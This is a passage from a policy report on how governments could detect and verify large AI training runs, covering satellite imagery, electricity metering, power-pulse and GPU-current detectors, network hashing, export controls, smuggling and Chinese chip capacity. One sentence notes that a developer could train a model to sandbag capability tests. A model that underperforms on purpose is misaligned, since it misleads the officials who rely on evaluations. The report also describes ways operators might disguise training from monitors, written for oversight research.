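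Images also give a rough idea of a site's size. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works out from that how much power the computers use. Further analysis suggests these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. For one Google building in Omaha, the seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

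*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building or how much power it uses. Images can still serve as an independent check on a company's statements about construction. The federation compared images of data centres in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with what companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. But images may miss some large sites, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

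Officials can use sales records to judge whether there is anything to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to named owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That many chips could still support about 30 large runs at once, and the records do not show where they are.

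Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that existing methods would usually find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner did not try to hide it. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. The 32,500 chips needed for a 90-day run fall within that range, so an official cannot rule out such a site from satellite images alone.

### Reading the grid

A site is much harder to hide from the company that supplies its electricity. Parshall examines what an American official could learn from utilities, starting with each customer's average load and load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while chips that train around the clock come close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. About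 85% of American commercial meters already take readings every hour or every 15 minutes, which is frequent enough for this test.

A customer might tamper with or bypass its meter, but utilities can also measure power further up the line. A substation sends electricity out along feeder lines, and if more power enters a feeder than its customers' meters and small losses account for, there is an unmetered load on the line. Using measurements from the Caltech campus, Parshall finds that even 16 H100s would show up in this comparison when they switched on, at five to seven times the background noise. A 52-megawatt site draws 2,000 times as much power as those chips and about eight times the typical peak load of an entire feeder, so the utility would almost certainly have had to build a special connection for it.

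Utilities have found much smaller loads than this. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that a typical grower drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro, the province's electricity company, compared readings from around 9,000 devices on its feeders and meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. Searches of businesses face less legal scrutiny in the United States than searches of homes, and Parshall notes that officials can sometimes use administrative warrants.

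Hidden chips are harder to find when they share a meter with a factory or other large electricity user. Parshall assumes that the host would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips, because otherwise their demand would be noticeable. Only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries, steel mills and semiconductor plants, use enough to hide 32 megawatts, and inspectors could visit all of them. But Parshall leaves out data centres and cryptocurrency mines, assuming that a treaty would require their owners to declare them. An ordinary reporting law might not cover the mines, which also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts.

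Smaller sites could be hidden in many more places, so inspectors would have to choose some at random to visit. Parshall estimates how many visits a year they would need to have a given chance of finding, within two years, at least one site used in a secret run.

| Size of secret run | Visits a year for a 90% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33,142 | 39,966 | 52,943 |
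| 10^26 FLOP | 5,350 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 621 | 804 | 1,220 |

For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

Inspectors can find a larger run with fewer visits because it uses more hidden sites, and they have to find only one. If they visit a fraction f of the possible hosts and there are k hidden sites, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − f)^k. For a 95% chance of finding the run, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the hosts if there were one hidden site, but only 3% if there were 100.

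The right target depends on how much a developer has to gain. In a formula that Parshall takes from the theory of arms-control inspections, breaking the rules pays only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Suppose a developer expects to make $1 billion from a secret model, but would lose that money and pay a $600 million fine if caught. Inspectors would deter the developer only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 62.5%. With the American maximum fine of $10,000, the chance would have to be almost 100%.

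The numbers in the table are calculated as if every visit to a host finds any chips that are there. They also leave out sites that generate their own power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart consider off-grid power a real possibility, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A private company would find this harder to hide, because large gas turbines are visible in images and require an air-quality permit in the United States.

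### Fifty-two megawatts in a fleet of 1,900

A developer with a large fleet has no need of a secret site. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, described how the company's revenue and computing capacity had grown together. That capacity rose from 200 megawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). A 52-megawatt run would have taken 26% of the capacity in 2023. By the end of 2025 it would have taken

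52 ÷ 1,900 = 2.7%

A hidden site adds 52 megawatts of demand to the grid. A run in a busy fleet would probably raise the company's electricity use by less than that, because the chips would otherwise be answering users' questions or running experiments, which also takes a good deal of power. An official who watched the company's total use would find no surplus.

The pattern of power use over time is more informative. Most training proceeds in repeated steps of about a second each. In each step, all the chips compute, then pause to combine their results, and their power use drops by around 30% during the pause. Because thousands of chips do this in unison, their swings add up to a regular pulse in the electricity supply. The power use of chips that answer users' questions also fluctuates, but without a steady rhythm.

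When *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* came out in April 2026, no published study had measured how often power readings would produce false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gave a first estimate in October. The researchers simulated the power use of a data centre that had declared only inference. In half of the simulations, a large training run had replaced the inference, and several smaller training jobs ran in the background throughout. Their detector looked for a pulse in five-minute recordings and could follow it as its speed changed, as happens in real training when a chip overheats or the network is congested. It found at least 96% of the runs that the operator had not tried to conceal, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

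A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period means about three false alarms a day at every meter, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a full day's readings into one verdict, which produced a false alarm for about one innocent facility in a thousand. They used this test on operators that deliberately disguised their training. Of eight kinds of disguise, only one often evaded detection over five minutes. The strongest form of that disguise evaded detection in 13% of runs after a day, and in small experiments it required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

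Nobody has yet tried the method on a real facility. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with real recordings, which data centre owners keep private. Some other work, such as answering a large batch of questions offline, also has a regular pulse in its power use and could set off the detector. Operators may also install batteries that smooth out the pulse, perhaps only to protect the grid. Inspectors would then have to put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

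The necessary meter is cheap and simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second. The utility meters that can reveal a hidden site take one every 15 minutes at best, so inspectors would need to install new ones. They would also need to choose where to put them, because the detector has been tested only when training was at least 20% of the load behind a meter. It still worked at 20%, the lowest share that Kimpson and colleagues tried. Epoch AI estimates that each building at OpenAI's Abilene site uses about 147 megawatts, so a 52-megawatt run would be 35% of one building's load. A meter on each building might therefore be enough if the run stayed in one building. At Colossus 2, the run would use only about 2% of the site's chips, so a single meter for the whole site would be far outside the range they tested.

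A more basic difficulty for a reporting duty is that the detector shows only that some kind of training is probably going on, which is neither surprising nor illegal at a frontier developer. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that it would also pick up permitted smaller runs, and that telling them apart and measuring them would take further evidence. The method would be most useful if developers had to declare which buildings they used only for inference, because a pulse in one of those buildings would contradict the declaration. In a company's research buildings, the official would still have to ask which runs had taken place and how large they were.

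### Closer to the chips

With sensors closer to the hardware, inspectors could check declared work in more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector needed no examples of forbidden training because it learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. During a day of testing, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

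The results depend on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the detector can end up classifying training as normal and missing it later, with no sign of a fault. In one test, contaminating about 5% of the recording used to set the alarm level completely hid a later run. The experiment also used a small model on a single chip, while frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips working together.

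Inspectors would need probes on only a small share of the chips. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were all H100s and inspectors put probes on 160 of them at random, there would be a 95% chance that any given run on 32,500 chips used at least one probed chip. But OpenAI could keep a secret run off those chips if it knew which they were. At one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours, the 160 probes would also produce more than 400 false alarms a day.

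Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes putting a device on every network link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of everything that passed, a short code that works like a fingerprint of the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, so they would learn nothing about the company's models or customers. They could later pick some hashes and require the company to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where others could check it against the work the company had declared. Checking 3,200 records at random would give a 96% chance of catching a company that had misreported one record in a thousand.

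The device is meant to stop the company from getting the results of a secret run out unnoticed, not to prevent the run itself. It would therefore be less useful against a developer that kept a model inside the data centre for its own research, although the model's answers would have to pass through the device to be used elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The scheme also needs guards or cameras to make sure nobody adds another cable, and a reliable way to repeat an AI computation exactly, which is still an open problem.

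No government is known to use any of these sensors to enforce a reporting duty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to confirm that developers had disclosed their runs. Satellite images and utility records are already available, so officials could start looking for hidden sites fairly quickly. At known sites, they would need new equipment and permission to install it. Until then, they would have to rely on questioning the company and on billing records, if an outside provider has them.

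### Finished models and the people who train them

An official can also look for unreported runs by testing released models. Erben and colleagues suggest that estimating compute from test scores could reveal undeclared runs as well as check declared ones. The official would estimate how much compute each new model took to train and look for any that seemed to be above the threshold but had no notification. This works no matter where the developer trained the model.

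As with checks on declared runs, good algorithms can make an honest developer look guilty. Parshall uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. If a developer is a year ahead of the methods the official assumes, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP will look as though it took 1.2 × 10^26. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests (known as sandbagging). And the official cannot test models that developers keep for themselves.

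Employees can fill some of that gap. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including whistleblowers, leaks and interviews by inspectors, as highly feasible within a year, whereas most of the sensors still need development. Electricians and technicians at a hidden site may not know what the chips are for, but they can report an unusual installation. Engineers at a known site can say where and when an unreported run took place, so an official could request the logs for those chips and dates.

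A government could give every notified run a registration number and require the company to display it wherever staff start or monitor the job. Engineers working on a very large run with no number would then know that something was wrong, whereas showing them each notification does not help when the company never filed one. The government could also keep the notifications themselves confidential.

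### Is computing too dispersed to watch?

A developer can divide its training among many sites that are each too small to notice, so some sceptics doubt that these searches can work. Rahman (2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*) finds that spreading a run of 10^26 FLOP this way is feasible, but that the hardware would cost about $3.8 billion and the model would be only as good as one trained with about a fifth of the compute in a single cluster.

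The objection is therefore strongest against low thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of an enforcement system to fail, because small sites look like ordinary buildings, which are very common. By Parshall's figures, inspectors looking for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would need to make about six times as many visits as for one of 10^26, and more than OSHA makes in a year. The EU's threshold is more exposed to this problem than the American one was.

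Few companies could afford to spread a 10^26 FLOP run across many small sites, and most that could are already on the official's list because of the chips they own or rent. Extra sites would be a poor way for them to hide a run, because they would have to buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware and trust many more people to keep the secret. They could instead use less than 3% of the chips they already have. An official with a limited budget would therefore do better to learn what happens inside the largest known data centres than to search the country for small ones.

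## Chips and developers outside the government's reach

To find out what is happening inside a data centre, a government needs legal authority over somebody who knows, such as the company that sold the chips, the provider that rents them out or the owner of the site. It can also put pressure on a developer that wants to sell its model in the country. Few governments have all of these options, so the same reporting duty can work well in one country and badly in another.

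### Sellers, providers, sites and markets

The United States has the most power over chip sales, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Its export rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and they depend partly on who owns the buyer. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS also wrote a rule in 2025 to extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Controlling sales gives the government limited information about how chips are used, since a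 seller may know where it sent a chip but not what the chip computes.

American authority over providers also covers their data centres abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are American companies, so officials in Washington can question them about a data centre in Frankfurt as well as one in Virginia.

The country where the chips are located has authority over the data centre that houses them. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but some countries that design no AI chips host many of them. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its government could require operators to report on their customers, and could send inspectors to check the reports.

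The EU relies on access to its market. Most of the world's AI compute is outside Europe, but the AI Act covers any developer that offers its model in the EU. The act also requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, so officials have someone to question. This works because few developers would give up such a large market. If a country with few chips and a small market, such as New Zealand, passed an identical law, developers might stop selling there. Such a country would have to rely mostly on what other governments told it.

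China has all of these powers over Chinese companies that use Chinese chips at home. Its government also plans where computing capacity goes, so it has a good idea of where the sites are. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 China had 633 large data centres, 60 "intelligent computing" centres and 14 national supercomputing centres. But when a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Beijing has authority over the customer but not over the seller or the site.

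### Four developers

The table applies these powers to four developers, each training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer and chips | Who knows of the run | Who can compel a report | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer on a US cloud | The developer. The provider knows roughly how much compute it used | The United States, though no general federal duty is in force. The EU, if the developer will sell the model there | The United States, through the provider, the site and the electricity company. The EU, mainly by questioning the developer |
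| European developer on US-owned chips in Europe | The developer. The American provider knows roughly how much compute it used | The EU, if the developer will sell the model there. The United States could question the provider | The EU and the host country, at the site. The United States, through the provider's head office |
| Chinese developer renting chips in a third country | The developer. The data centre's operator knows roughly how much compute it used | China, from the developer. The host country, from the operator. The United States, indirectly, through export licences | The host country, at the site. The United States, through the operator's records if it can get them |
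| Chinese developer on Huawei chips at home | The developer and the owner of the data centre | China. The EU, if the developer will sell the model there | China. Others can estimate the size of the site and test the finished model |

The United States could check the American developer's run more thoroughly than any other government could check any of the four, but it does not require the developer to report. Congress could pass a law requiring this without help from abroad.

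When a European developer trains a large model on chips in Europe rented from an American provider, the developer has a clear duty to notify officials, who can reach both the company and the data center. But the provider holds the billing records, and the AI Act does not require it to report on its customers. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* describes a January 2024 proposal that would have required the provider to report the run to the US government, because the customer was foreign. The EU would have received no such report, even though the developer and the chips were both in Europe.

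A Chinese developer that trains its model on Huawei chips answers mainly to the Chinese government. If it offers the model in Europe, the European Commission can demand a notification and fine the developer for refusing. To check the developer's compute figure, the Commission would have to ask it for more evidence or estimate the compute from the model's test scores. The Commission could not send inspectors to the training site, and Huawei would have no duty to confirm how many chips the developer used.

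The remaining case, a Chinese developer renting chips in a third country, is the one that American law has just changed.

### The American rule on remote use

Until this November, US export controls covered physical chips but not remote access to them. BIS decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore lawfully rent them in Malaysia.

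ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that China rents about 1 million H100-equivalents of computing power abroad in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure roughly equals what Chinese companies were known to own at the end of 2025, and is enough for some 30 large runs at once. The forecast was published in October, before the new rule.

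The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The test is where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports.

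Morrison Foerster gives the line for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). This measure multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working in 16 bits that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the line is at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need over ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP and just over one year for 10^25, so a cluster that small is too slow for large runs. The cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order was about 101,000 H100s, which left out many clusters that could complete a large run in a reasonable time. A developer might still try to rent 700 chips from each of 47 unrelated operators, but the rule adds together data centres that work as a unified whole, and splitting the run across so many sites would make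 training slower and more expensive.

American officials will mostly learn who is renting computing power and where. To judge an application, BIS will presumably need to know which Chinese company wants the computing power, which data centre will supply it and how much. Operators and exporters must also investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, which should leave records that officials can request later. These checks would begin to answer the objection in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without checks on customers.

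The rule also helps the government count chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher than normal risk that chips will end up with forbidden buyers. Chips for American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A separate BIS rule from January 2026, covering chip sales to China itself, requires sellers applying for a licence to list remote users in China and seven other places.

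None of this requires anyone to report training runs. BIS would know from a licence for 40,000 H100s that a Chinese developer could carry out a large run, but the developer might use the chips to serve a chatbot. To find out about large runs, BIS would need to make reporting them a condition of the licence. Even then, the operator, like any cloud provider, could measure the amount of computing much more easily than its purpose.

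Operators already have to judge purpose in one respect, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products and videos for users. This exemption may be hard to enforce. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that many recommenders now run on large transformers, the same kind of model as a chatbot. A customer could truthfully report training a transformer on thousands of chips and lie only about the model's purpose.

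More fundamentally, restricting access can leave the government knowing less about training. The January 2024 proposal would have let foreign customers keep renting from American providers, as long as the providers reported those customers' large runs. The new rule may make those customers leave. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* warned in 2024 that customers can often replace American cloud services with foreign ones, and suggested that in such cases it may be better to keep them where the United States can observe them. If BIS refuses most applications, some Chinese developers will train on Huawei chips at home, where American officials can see less.

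It is too early to know how the rule will work. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms. Malaysia's trade minister said that data-centre operators should comply, and Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group thinks Washington is more likely to take a middle path than to enforce its controls firmly or treat them as something to bargain with. A bargain could easily weaken the licence requirement just as officials were starting to learn from it.

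### Smuggled chips

Because of smuggling, a manufacturer's sales data may show a delivery to a buyer in Southeast Asia when the chips are running in China. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 is too low because it leaves out smuggled chips.

Nobody has a good public figure for the size of the error. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, as saying that a $2.5 billion smuggling case announced by the Justice Department would be the largest export-control violation in American history. At Nvidia's average 2024 price of $28,200 for an H100 or H200, $2.5 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. Even if half went to servers and networking, the rest would buy about 44,000 chips, enough for one large run if they were all in the same cluster.

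Other reports give larger sums. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, says that Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips. The Information connects the head of Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's customers, with more than $7 billion of sales to China. Jensen Huang told Congress in early December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. These figures may not all be for smuggled chips, since until November a company outside China could often let Chinese customers use its chips remotely without breaking American law.

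Whether reporting is complete depends less on the exact number of smuggled chips than on who holds them. If smugglers sell them in small batches to hundreds of buyers, no single buyer can carry out a large run, but a developer that collects 32,500 can do so using chips that American records list as somebody else's.

### What China can train on its own chips

Chinese chips are a different problem because they were never in American sales records. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

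Memory is the main constraint on Chinese AI chip production. AI chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough of these stacks. Epoch AI thinks that about 430,000 of this year's Huawei chips use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until the end of 2028.

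Huawei's production is small compared with Nvidia's, but it is still enough for many large training runs. Dividing 880,000 by 32,500 gives 27, so Huawei's production in this one year could in theory support 27 large runs at once, though it would support fewer in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, which lowers utilisation. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but says they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost when they have to.

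Outsiders can learn a lot about where Huawei's chips are. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch AI's satellite method to a campus in Inner Mongolia. They ruled out one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. For four others, they estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts from the cooling equipment. Water vapour above a tower and the blur of turning fans helped show which buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

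Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7% of their estimate for Colossus 2. If the whole campus worked on one job at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, or in 72 days at 20%. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the low end is enough for a large run. They know of only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though their search may have missed some. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

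An American or European official could therefore put Horinger on a list of places capable of a large training run. But Cottier and Bye had to infer the type of chip from sales figures, and they think many customers probably use the campus. Their images cannot show whether any customer is training a large model.

Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats as technically open to question. If each chip matched Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, the cluster would equal about 38,000 H100s, slightly more than a large run needs to finish in 90 days. Training compute cannot be calculated from the parameter count alone, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meituan crossed 10^26 FLOP.

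### Do export controls make runs harder to see?

Large training runs are easiest to detect when everyone who wants to train a large model has to buy chips from a few American designers. If the US government restricts those sales, buyers have a reason to look elsewhere, and American officials cannot use Nvidia's records to trace chips bought from Huawei. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, made a broader version of this argument about a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. It warned that the rule could help create a rival set of chips and software led by China. The current administration never enforced that rule and has formally withdrawn it, but the November controls create some of the same incentives.

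Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs as well as inference. The think tank CNAS (2025) found growing interest among American allies in computing from outside the United States.

The usual reply is that Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States this year. Epoch AI's figure of just under 4% of Nvidia's output is higher than either source suggests, partly because it includes chips made with foreign memory.

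China is short of computing power, so Huawei has few chips to spare for buyers in Brazil or Indonesia. Records of American sales will probably continue to cover most of the chips in those countries, and the whole world is unlikely to train on Huawei chips soon. This is much less reassuring about China itself, where 4% of Nvidia's output is plenty for several unreported runs.

Selling more Nvidia chips to China would improve American records of who had them, but it would also increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Few people who worry about Chinese capabilities would accept that for better records, particularly since sales records would not reveal training runs.

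### What governments could tell one another

Some of the gaps in the table arise because one government needs records that another could obtain. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 20,000 H100s in Malaysia for 90 days, then post-trains it on 20,000 in Norway for another 90. At 40% utilisation, each stage takes about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither government would see more than 10^26 FLOP, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26. The two governments could discover this by comparing their providers' reports, but only if both collected reports on customers well below the threshold.

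Sharing sales records would also help expose smuggling. The United States could give Malaysia the serial numbers of chips that exporters reported sending there, and Malaysian inspectors could look for them. The European Commission could ask Washington to obtain an American provider's records, then use them to check a developer's notification. In each case, one government has reason to want evidence that another holds or can obtain.

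It is unclear whether any governments exchange information about individual training runs. Officials might keep such an arrangement secret because notifications contain sensitive commercial information. But secrecy laws would make an exchange difficult to set up, and the US government has no new notifications to share.

Governments already cooperate on testing models and protecting exported chips, but not on reporting large training runs. Several governments' AI safety institutes formed a network for model testing in November 2024. An American export programme from October 2024 allowed a foreign data centre to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but its government first had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). That assurance concerned how the data centre would protect its chips. A similar agreement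 could require the host government to pass on the names of customers with enough chips for a large run.

The November rule relies more on pressure. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. This gives host governments a reason to act against smugglers, but it may also discourage them from reporting missing chips, because they would be supplying evidence against themselves. Washington could encourage honest reports by promising not to penalise countries for problems they disclose promptly.

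Sharing information with China would fill the largest gap, since only the Chinese government can inspect a site like Horinger. But it would require that government to tell a rival how much computing power Chinese companies have, while the rival is using export controls to limit that power.

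## What a notification shows about frontier development and what it leaves out

Even when a developer's notification is accurate, an official still has to work out what it shows about AI development. The invented example below uses the main items that Erben and colleagues propose for a notice filed when a developer commits its chips. It also includes an entry on security, one of the subjects of the planned American questionnaire.

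| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Example AI, an American company |
| Site | Two buildings of a rented data centre in Ohio |
| Chips | 40,000 Nvidia Blackwells (100,000 H100-equivalents) |
| Expected utilisation | 40% |
| Pre-training | 1 February to 2 May 2027, 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Post-training | 2 May to 1 June 2027, 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Expected total | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Model and data | 1 trillion active parameters, 51 trillion tokens |
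| Security | Encrypted weights, which 60 named employees can copy; a yearly test of the site's defences by an outside firm |

The figures are consistent. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 120 days, and multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training.

### Who is ahead, how fast runs grow and when to test

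The official can tell that Example AI is close to the frontier, because its run is about four-fifths the size of Grok 4's, the largest in Epoch AI's records. The company can also raise a lot of money, since the chips alone would cost $576 million at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. If Example AI was not on the official's list of capable developers, they should find out why. With notifications from every developer, the official could rank the runs by size and choose 10 to 20 models for close examination, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

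A series of notifications from one company shows how fast its runs are growing. If Example AI had reported a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, its compute would have grown 3.4-fold, and at that rate it would reach 10^27 FLOP about nine months after the new run. This growth is slower than the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI finds for frontier language models. The company may be short of chips, or it may have decided that experiments and inference are a better use of them. The official could not tell which from the two notifications.

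The dates are probably the most useful part, because they let officials plan the work of their few testers. They could examine an early version after pre-training ends on 2 May and the finished model from 1 June. If two other developers also expected to finish in June, officials would have months to hire more testers or agree on the order in which to test the models. The voluntary American framework of 2026 allows at most 30 days of early access, but a notification in January would give testers more than four months to prepare.

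### Equal compute, unequal models

The official cannot tell from the notification how capable the model will be. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted for this reason. Ansari (2026) summarises her case in *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments could oversee the use of finished models. She argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore ways developers can improve a model's results after training. If she is right, Example AI's 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP run could produce a less dangerous model than a rival's 10^26 FLOP run.

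Erben and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, because models now also gain ability from longer reasoning when they answer, from synthetic data from other models, and from learning from their own attempts. They still consider training compute the best proxy available before deployment, because an official can estimate it early and other people can check it. They would use it to identify the most advanced models of the day rather than treat a given number of FLOP as a fixed level of capability.

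This reply works if ranking models by compute gives roughly the same order as ranking them by capability. A few mistakes would not matter much, because the official is choosing 10 to 20 models, and one that should rank fourth would still be chosen if it ranked ninth. The reply fails for a model that is among the most capable but used too little compute to make the list. Ansari argues that developers can already build such models and treats thresholds as a useful but insufficient first screen, which is close to the position of Erben and colleagues. Hooker's objection is much stronger against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger than against one that uses it to decide whose model to test.

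Better algorithms make notifications from different years hard to compare. By the estimate Parshall used, the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year. Matching Example AI's run with the methods of a year earlier would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. But the notification has no entry for methods, and developers guard them closely. Officials could adjust for the industry's average progress, but they would then underestimate the company they most need to notice, one that has just made a discovery.

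Capabilities can also improve faster for reasons that a compute total does not show. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning in post-training and to let models reason at length before answering. These changes came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task. If so, the kind of post-training matters as well as the amount, and an official who read that Example AI had used 10^26 FLOP for post-training would still not know which skills to test first.

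### Whose compute counts

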